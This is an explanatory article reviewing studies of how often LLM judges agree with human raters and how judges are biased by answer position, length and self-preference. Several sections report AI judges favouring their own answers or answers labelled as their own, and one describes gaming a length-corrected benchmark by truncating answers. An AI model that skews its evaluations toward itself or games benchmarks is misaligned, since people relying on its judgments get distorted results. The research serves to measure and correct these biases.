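# How often language-model judges agree with human raters, and the biases of both

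## Measuring how often a language-model judge agrees with people

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades other models' answers. It reads a question and one or more answers, usually with some instructions on what makes an answer good, and returns a score or picks a winner. Developers use LLM judges to compare versions of a chatbot, rank models on public benchmarks, and produce preference labels for training new models. Human raters can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive. The case for using an LLM judge instead therefore depends on how often its verdicts match those of people. Much of that case goes back to a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. The meaning of that figure depends on which cases the researchers counted and how much agreement guessing alone would have produced.

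### From word overlap to model judges

Before LLM judges, researchers scored generated text mostly by word overlap. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, count the words or short phrases that a model's output shares with a reference text written by a person. This is tolerable when there are only a few right ways to say something, but a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has many good answers that share few words with any one reference. These measures also require someone to write the reference first.

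*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to give a short explanation before the verdict. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to the prompt, which helps most in mathematics. On ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out separately. Pairwise comparison can pick up finer differences than single-answer grading, but the number of pairs grows with the square of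 the number of models. Single-answer grading scales better, though its scores may shift if the judge model changes.

Two other papers from 2023 tested model judges on older text-generation tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave models and human raters the same instructions. Three certified English teachers rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a much weaker early model, from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. The teachers scored the human stories higher on all four. So did ChatGPT and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, while two weaker models showed no clear preference. Agreement on individual stories was much weaker. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters order pairs of items, ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance between text-davinci-003 and the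 teachers' average. Leaving ties aside, this means the model and the teachers put about 56% of story pairs in the same order for grammar and about 72% for relevance.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) came closer to human ratings using GPT-4. Its prompt states a criterion such as coherence, has the model write its own list of evaluation steps, and then asks for a score, typically from 1 to 5. Models tend to return the same whole number repeatedly, so the researchers sampled GPT-4 twenty times per text and averaged the scores. They compared these averages with human scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match, from -1 for reversed to 1 for identical. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, the correlation was 0.514, compared with 0.165 to 0.205 for three versions of ROUGE. On a set of dialogue replies, it was 0.588, compared with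 0.244 for ROUGE and 0.259 for BLEU.

None of these numbers is an agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. A rank correlation depends only on order. Suppose a teacher gives four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The Spearman correlation is 1, although the two never agree on a score. Similarly, text-davinci-003 scored higher than the teachers did, rating the relevance of the human stories at 4.40 on average, compared with their 3.35. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, reports both correlation and agreement for the same ratings. On the coherence of summaries, the small model Phi-4-mini had a Spearman correlation of 0.405 with human raters but a chance-corrected agreement of 0.019, which is close to zero. A judge like that might still help to rank systems, but it would be useless for deciding which summaries deserve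 at least a 4.

### The 2023 agreement study

Zheng and colleagues measured agreement directly, using two sets of human votes. For the first, they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing and coding. They collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions, producing around 3,000 votes. The second set came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The researchers randomly sampled 3,000 of the site's first 30,000 votes.

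They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They showed GPT-4 every pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, because LLM judges often favor an answer for its position in the prompt. If the verdict changed with the order, they counted it as a tie. They computed agreement both with and without ties. The MT-Bench rows below are for the first question in each two-turn conversation.

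| Raters compared | Ties counted | Ties excluded | Votes left after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, MT-Bench | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 | 64% |
| Experts and other experts, MT-Bench | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 | 66% |
| GPT-4 and users, Arena | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and users, Arena | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 | 51% |
| Claude and users, Arena | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 | 48% |

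The figures for the follow-up questions are almost the same, except that when ties are counted, experts agreed with each other 67% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with experts 66% of the time.

The well-known "over 80%" agreement figure excludes ties. It is based on 859 of 1,343 votes and leaves out more than a third of the votes, in which the expert or GPT-4 called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. GPT-4 and the experts agreed on about 886 of the 1,343 votes and about 730 of the 859, so they agreed on roughly 156 of the 484 excluded votes, or 32%. Guessing among three verdicts would produce about the same rate.

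Excluding ties also makes an inconsistent judge look better. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude come within four points of GPT-4 when ties are excluded, but trail it by ten points or more when ties are counted. Both changed their verdicts with the order of the answers more often than GPT-4 did, and each such change was counted as a tie and therefore excluded. Anyone who reports a rate that excludes ties should also report the share of votes it covers.

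The choice of models affects measured agreement about as much as the treatment of ties. When Zheng and colleagues excluded ties and grouped the votes by model pair, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Many of the comparisons were easy because the six models included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. Someone who uses a judge to choose between two versions of the same system can expect agreement closer to 70%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

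GPT-4's 85% agreement with the experts, against 81% among the experts themselves, does not show that GPT-4 judged better than they did. As Zheng and colleagues explain in their appendix, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so their agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three. Zheng and colleagues calculated that such a judge could have reached at most 90% agreement with their first-turn votes with ties excluded, and 81% with ties counted. GPT-4 came close to the limit with ties excluded, at 85%, but fell well short with ties counted, at 66%.

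They also showed people GPT-4's explanation whenever its verdict differed from theirs. People found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This may be because many of the disagreements were close calls, or because GPT-4 writes persuasive explanations whether or not it is right, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who never read the answers will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

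kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If raters use every verdict equally often, p_e is 50% with ties excluded (two verdicts) and about 33% with ties counted (three verdicts). GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, and its 66% with ties gives (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49. The same calculation for agreement between experts gives 0.62 without ties and about 0.45 with them.

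Assuming that raters use each verdict equally often is a simplification, and sometimes a bad one. If both raters choose the first answer 90% of the time, they will agree in 82% of cases by chance, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Agreement between judges and experts on MT-Bench has hardly changed since 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, agreement with the experts, excluding ties, ranged from 79% (GPT-5.4-mini) to 85% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), no higher than GPT-4's in 2023. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released about a year apart, all scored 0.45 or 0.46. The study turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the newer judges might do somewhat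 better in normal use. But the experts disagree with one another, which also limits how high any judge's agreement can be.

Norman and colleagues call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". It is between 34 and 41 points for every judge on MT-Bench. They attribute it to chance agreement, which is about one third with three balanced verdicts, and say that an agreement rate of 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But under the kappa formula, 85% agreement with chance agreement of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%, which balanced verdicts cannot produce.

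Their definitions suggest another reason for the drop. The agreement rate leaves out every item that the human rater called a tie, while kappa, as they describe it, compares the judge with the whole set of human labels, apparently including ties. If so, the two figures describe different sets of cases. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement rate of about 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties counted. On this reading, about 20 points of the drop come from including ties and about 17 from correcting for chance.

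Their results on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired better and worse answers, fit this explanation. The human labels there contain no ties. With chance agreement at 50%, GPT-4o's agreement rate of 0.883 should give a kappa of 0.766, and the reported value is 0.745. The formula is off by about 2 points here, compared with about 30 points where there are ties to add back.

So a kappa of 0.48 doesn't mean that judges can barely tell a good answer from a bad one. Where people had a clear preference, an agreement rate of 85% still amounts to a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the remaining disagreement is over when two answers are equally good, and people don't agree well with each other on that either.

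### Judges as a source of training labels

Many chatbots learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An LLM judge can supply the comparisons instead. A practical test of its agreement with people is whether the resulting chatbot is as good as one trained on human comparisons.

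In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 13 simulated raters by prompting several OpenAI models in different ways. They compared the pool with the majority vote of three crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. The simulated raters matched the majority 65% of the time, and another human rater matched it 66% of the time. Every rater had to pick a winner, so chance agreement is around 50%, and 65% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.30. With three equally likely verdicts, the same 65% would correspond to about 0.48. Agreement may have been low partly because the comparisons were hard. In the project's training data, both answers in a pair came from the same small model.

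For training, Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the simulated labels at random, to imitate the inconsistency of real people. They wanted a cheap test bed that would rank training methods as human feedback ranks them, and the noisy labels served that purpose. Across 11 systems, the simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. As a way of making a good chatbot, the noisy labels failed. Human raters compared each trained model with text-davinci-003:

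| Source of the preference labels | Win rate according to human raters |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| Simulated pool with a quarter of labels flipped | 43% |
| No preference training | 44% |

GPT-4's labels thus produced a 6-point improvement, compared with 11 points for human labels. With human labels, training to raise the reward model's score helped up to a point, after which people liked the answers less. This decline did not appear when GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the evaluation. A team that relied on GPT-4 for both would have concluded that it could keep optimizing for much longer than human ratings would have supported.

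Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had better results with AI labels. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF uses AI feedback instead.) They showed Google's PaLM 2 model two answers, asked it for its reasoning, and read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the better answer. They did this with the answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities to cancel any preference for position. This gives a graded label, such as 60% for the first answer, which carries more information than only naming the better answer.

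To measure agreement, they turned each graded label into a plain choice and counted how often it matched the human one. For summarization, they included only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. This removes close calls, which tends to raise the agreement rate, so the result is not comparable to AlpacaFarm's 65%.

In their more telling comparison, people rated the finished models. The model trained on AI labels beat a baseline without preference training in 71% of summarization comparisons, and the model trained on human labels beat it in 73%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two models were about even when compared directly. In dialogue meant to avoid harm, raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline.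 Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label worked no better than using human labels alone, at least in the setup they tried.

These two studies used different tasks and models, so averaging their results would be rash. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accepts that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue. It adds that a biased judge can distort the objective the trained model learns, and that many systems therefore keep some human supervision.

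### How agreement varies by task

Most of the figures so far concern general chat and do not carry over well to other work. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM judges with human annotations on 20 language tasks. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), reliability varied with the property being judged and the expertise of the human annotators. Norman and colleagues report that the study covered 11 judges and that it recommended checking a judge against human labels from the task at hand before using it.

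Rao and Callison-Burch's own data show the spread clearly. In September 2026 they gave written criteria to three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and counted how often each judge's rating matched the rounded average of the human ratings. On six sets of material, they could also score each human rater against the average of the others.

| Material rated | Three LLM judges | Human raters |
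|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 14–30% | 51% |
| Single turns of a dialogue | 58–61% | 64% |
| Whole dialogues | 47–57% | 65% |
| Long answers to questions | 65–72% | 55% |
| Dialogue replies, Topical-Chat | 59–66% | 62% |
| Dialogue replies, PersonaChat | 58–61% | 73% |

These are shares of exact matches on scales with different numbers of levels, so the gap between the columns is more informative than either value alone. The essays are the worst case. Part of the problem is that every LLM judge rated the material lower than people did on six of the study's seven rating-scale sets. A constant shift like that would be easy to correct with a few human labels if it were the only fault. But the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets, so a second LLM judge agreeing with the first is weak evidence that either matches human opinion.

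Small language-model judges can agree poorly with people even when people agree closely with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between pairs of people averaged 0.967. Two small models run locally, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score. LLaMA-3-8B also scored the answers 23 points too high on average.

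On the long answers in the table, none of the three judges matched the human label significantly more often than a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. That rule matches the label 68% of the time. The long answers look like the judges' best result because all three matched the human label more often than individual people did.

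## Testing a judge for position bias and self-preference

Some disagreement between LLM judges and people is unrelated to the quality of the answers. A judge may prefer an answer because it comes first in the prompt (position bias) or because the judge wrote it (self-preference). Position bias is easy to test for, even without human labels, by swapping the order of the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. Self-preference is much harder to isolate, because the judge's own answers may actually be better.

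### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 agreement study. The conflict rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

Zheng and colleagues made a deliberately difficult test of position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude favored whichever answer came first in 75% of cases and never favored whichever came second. Part of this bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias leaned toward the second answer.

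In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged chatbots' answers to 80 questions. They scored answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, against answers from either ChatGPT or the weaker Alpaca-13B. The prompt told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its verdict.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflict rate |
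|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, a researcher could have made either of the chatbots being compared look far better than the other just by choosing the order of their answers.

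Position bias affects close pairs most because it works roughly like a small bonus. Suppose a judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first. Two answers worth 8 and 7.5 will each win when placed first, but an answer worth 8 will beat one worth 4 in either order. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4's verdicts, which often changed with the order when the two scores were within a point of each other and were fairly stable when they were at least three points apart. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) confirmed it on a larger scale, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 judgments. Position bias depended strongly on the quality gap and only weakly on the length of the material in the prompt. A low conflict rate on very unequal models is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be consistent when comparing two versions of the same system.

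### Correcting for position

Wang and colleagues tried three fixes. The first was to ask for the explanation before the score, because a language model writes from left to right and an explanation that comes after the score cannot influence it. They also sampled several explanations and scores for each pair and averaged the scores.

The second fix was to average over both orders. With k samples in each order, the final score of an answer R is

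score(R) = (S_1 + … + S_k + S′_1 + … + S′_k) / 2k

where the S values are R's scores when it comes first and the S′ values are its scores when it comes second. If coming first adds a fixed bonus b, both answers' averages rise by b/2 and the difference between them stays the same.

The third fix was to send the least certain cases to people. Sampling the judge three times in each order gave six verdicts per pair, each a win, tie or loss. The researchers measured how mixed these verdicts were by their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each verdict. Entropy is 0 when all six verdicts are the same, 0.69 when they split three to three, and 1.10 when they split evenly three ways. People then judged the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy.

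To check the results, three of the researchers labeled all 80 Vicuna–ChatGPT pairs, and their majority vote served as the answer key. Ties counted as a third verdict.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Score, then explanation | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation, then score | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, six samples in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |
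| The same, with people judging 20% of pairs | 73.8% | 71.3% |

The third and fourth rows use the same number of samples, so the gap between them shows what swapping the order adds. For GPT-4 it is 1.6 points, or about one question in 80. Most of the automatic improvement came from explaining first and sampling repeatedly. Explaining first may do less for position bias than for accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways of reading out a judge's verdict. It found that leaving out written reasoning reduced the most extreme differences between the two orders, even when it increased the average difference.

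GPT-4 with some human help appears to beat the individual human raters, who averaged 71.7%, but both scores are inflated. Each rater was graded against a majority that included their own vote. When at least two of the three raters agree on a pair, at least two match the majority, so the raters' average on such pairs cannot fall below 67%. GPT-4 working alone had no such minimum. Human help inflated GPT-4's score because the labels for the 16 pairs sent to people came from the same kind of majority vote as the answer key, so those pairs were presumably guaranteed to be marked correct.

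If so, GPT-4 got 43 of the other 64 pairs right, or 67%. Before the human labels, it was right on 50 of all 80, so it had got only 7 of the 16 uncertain pairs right. The entropy measure therefore picked out pairs where GPT-4 was weak, and having humans label a random 16 would have helped less.

When a judge picks a winner without giving scores to average, a verdict that changes with the order of the answers can be counted as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. They note that assigning the order at random also works at large scale, because the bias evens out across many comparisons. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They did not adopt this method, partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

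### Position bias in newer judges

Some recent judges have almost no position bias on MT-Bench, and others still have a lot. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Across their 21 judges, this difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the time. A model's maker and release date don't reliably predict its bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, although it belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, scored 0.083, compared with 0.045 for the older GPT-4o.

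Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeatability of the judges tested for it, at 0.992, where 1 means the same verdicts every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Rerunning either judge on the same prompts would not reveal its bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable.

The average bias can also understate how often a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, because changes favoring the first position cancel out those favoring the second. GPT-4o-mini had an average bias of only 0.047 on MT-Bench but changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, it changed its verdict on 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder set. Conflict rates can still be very high for small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports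 rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, on 1,120 pairs. Users should therefore run the swap test on the judge and task they plan to use, and report the conflict rate along with the average bias.

### Do judges recognize their own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for it by comparing the win rates models received from LLM judges with those they received from people. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges also favored some other models. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to determine whether the judges showed self-preference.

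One possible cause of self-preference is that judges recognize their own style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on summaries of news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. They showed pairs of summaries, one by the judge and one by another model or a person, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They asked the judge which summary was better in one test and which it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

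All three models favored their own summaries, and differences in quality could not fully explain this. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 should give its own a 40% chance. Instead, the two probabilities added up to more than 100%.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both passed 90% accuracy, and their self-preference rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize themselves. The judges did not generally prefer the summaries that the newly trained models wrote, so better writing did not seem to explain the increase. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same linear trend.

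This suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. The training also made the models more confident in their pairwise answers, which could raise both measures. A more direct test labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labeled as their own. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels made no clear difference, and it made none for Llama 2 on either collection.

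### Separating self-preference from ordinary error

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used math, factual and coding questions whose answers they could check. Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of seven others. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When exactly one of the two answers to a math problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its answer was the correct one 97% of the time.

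But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. The two figures are compatible because such cases were rare for a model this good at math. The 86% may not reflect strong self-preference, because a model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may well repeat it when grading, and would then approve the wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

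Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by changing the answer's author. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. The table gives some of their results, with the difference in percentage points.

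| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference from the control | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

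Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. That share was almost zero in math and larger on tasks such as judging truthfulness. Some of the larger models still clearly favored themselves on factual questions.

The negative results for GPT-4 come from the kind of summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, so they seem to overturn the best-known evidence for self-preference. I would be cautious about them because GPT-5 decided which summary was worse. I infer from the figures that GPT-4 voted for other models' "worse" summaries about 67% to 70% of the time, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 apparently judged summaries by different standards. The control is more convincing in math and coding, where the researchers could check the answers.

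### Objective criteria and authorship labels

Clear criteria do not remove self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge their own and one another's work against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a given test. They counted how often each judge marked a failed criterion as passed, then divided the judge's rate of such mistakes on its own work by its average rate on work by unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

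On a set of programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 of 5,685 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38%. The ratio is so high because it wrongly passed an average of only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. The 128 mistakes barely lower its accuracy because they are only about 0.2% of its verdicts on all twelve models. They still matter for a ranking, since they add about 2 points to GPT-5's own pass rate of 94%.

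GPT-5's failures may also be subtler than those of weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. This control resembles the one Roytburg and colleagues used, and here a large gap remains. The gap could still arise if GPT-5 misread a problem the same way when programming and when judging. Most judges had far smaller ratios, and on the text-instruction criteria all twelve were between 0.98 and 1.47.

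Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they applied their control. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without being told who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets (at least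 81% of their ratings fell on two neighboring scores). The result doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary prose, where a judge has more clues to the author.

Judges scored the same set 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to another language model, regardless of who had chosen it. All ten judges showed a difference in this direction. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale, though it slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Removing authorship information from the judge's prompt is an easy precaution, especially in systems that ask a model to review and revise its own work.

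### Judges from other families and panels

A judge that wrote none of the answers cannot show self-preference in the narrow sense of favoring its own. The judge should also come from a different model family than the models it judges. In the programming test, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass a failed answer from gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as one from an unrelated model. An outside judge can still have position bias and miss a strong model's subtle errors.

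A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from five families by majority vote. On the programming problems, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's work and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On the text instructions, the changes were small and not statistically significant. GPT-5 had one of the five votes, so at least two judges from other families had to approve a failed test for the panel to pass it. Much of the remaining fourfold difference must therefore have a cause other than GPT-5 favoring itself, most likely that its errors are hard to spot.

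Panels also fail when their members make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve models had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". The five judges still agreed with one another more often than they would by chance, which means they tended to mark the same failures as met. Adding more judges that make the same mistakes would not correct those verdicts. A panel also still needs the swap test. If most of its members favor whichever answer comes first, the majority vote will too, unless each member sees both orders.

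## Correcting for length and style, and comparing judge-scored rankings with human votes

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Swapping the order of the answers cannot detect it, because the longer answer is still longer. Comparing a judge with human raters may not detect it either, since people also tend to favor long answers.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). The padding was crude, so a judge that passes this test may still favor answers that are long in more ordinary ways.

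### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and an LLM judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a model could change its win rate by changing the length of its answers. They told several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, then scored the answers with and without a correction for length.

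| Model | Concise answers, raw → corrected | Standard answers, raw → corrected | Detailed answers, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

The first row compares GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers. Adding one sentence to the prompt moved its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%.

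The correction uses logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the overall difference in strength between the two models. The instruction term allows for the fact that the baseline is better at some tasks than others. The length term is

φ × tanh((length of the model's answer − length of the baseline's answer) / s)

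where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ measures how strongly the verdict depends on length. The tanh function flattens out, so going from 2,000 extra words to 3,000 matters less than going from none to 1,000. The regression can separate length from strength because a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on some instructions and shorter on others.

The calculation has four steps:

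1. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Fit the remaining terms separately for each model, so that adding a new model does not change the old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero.
4. Predict the win probability for each instruction again and average the results.

If a model's answers are as good as the baseline's but one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.6, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46. The predicted win rate is then 61%, compared with 50% without the length term.

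The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to 41.9–51.6%. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because some left out useful content. Verbosity could still help a weaker model. Claude 2.1's detailed answers scored 30.3%, just above the 30.2% for GPT-4's standard answers.

A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple regression attributed the losses to the short length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ small, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%.

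Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for length. If the improvement is real, length probably influenced AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, more than it influenced Arena's voters.

### Arena-Hard-Auto

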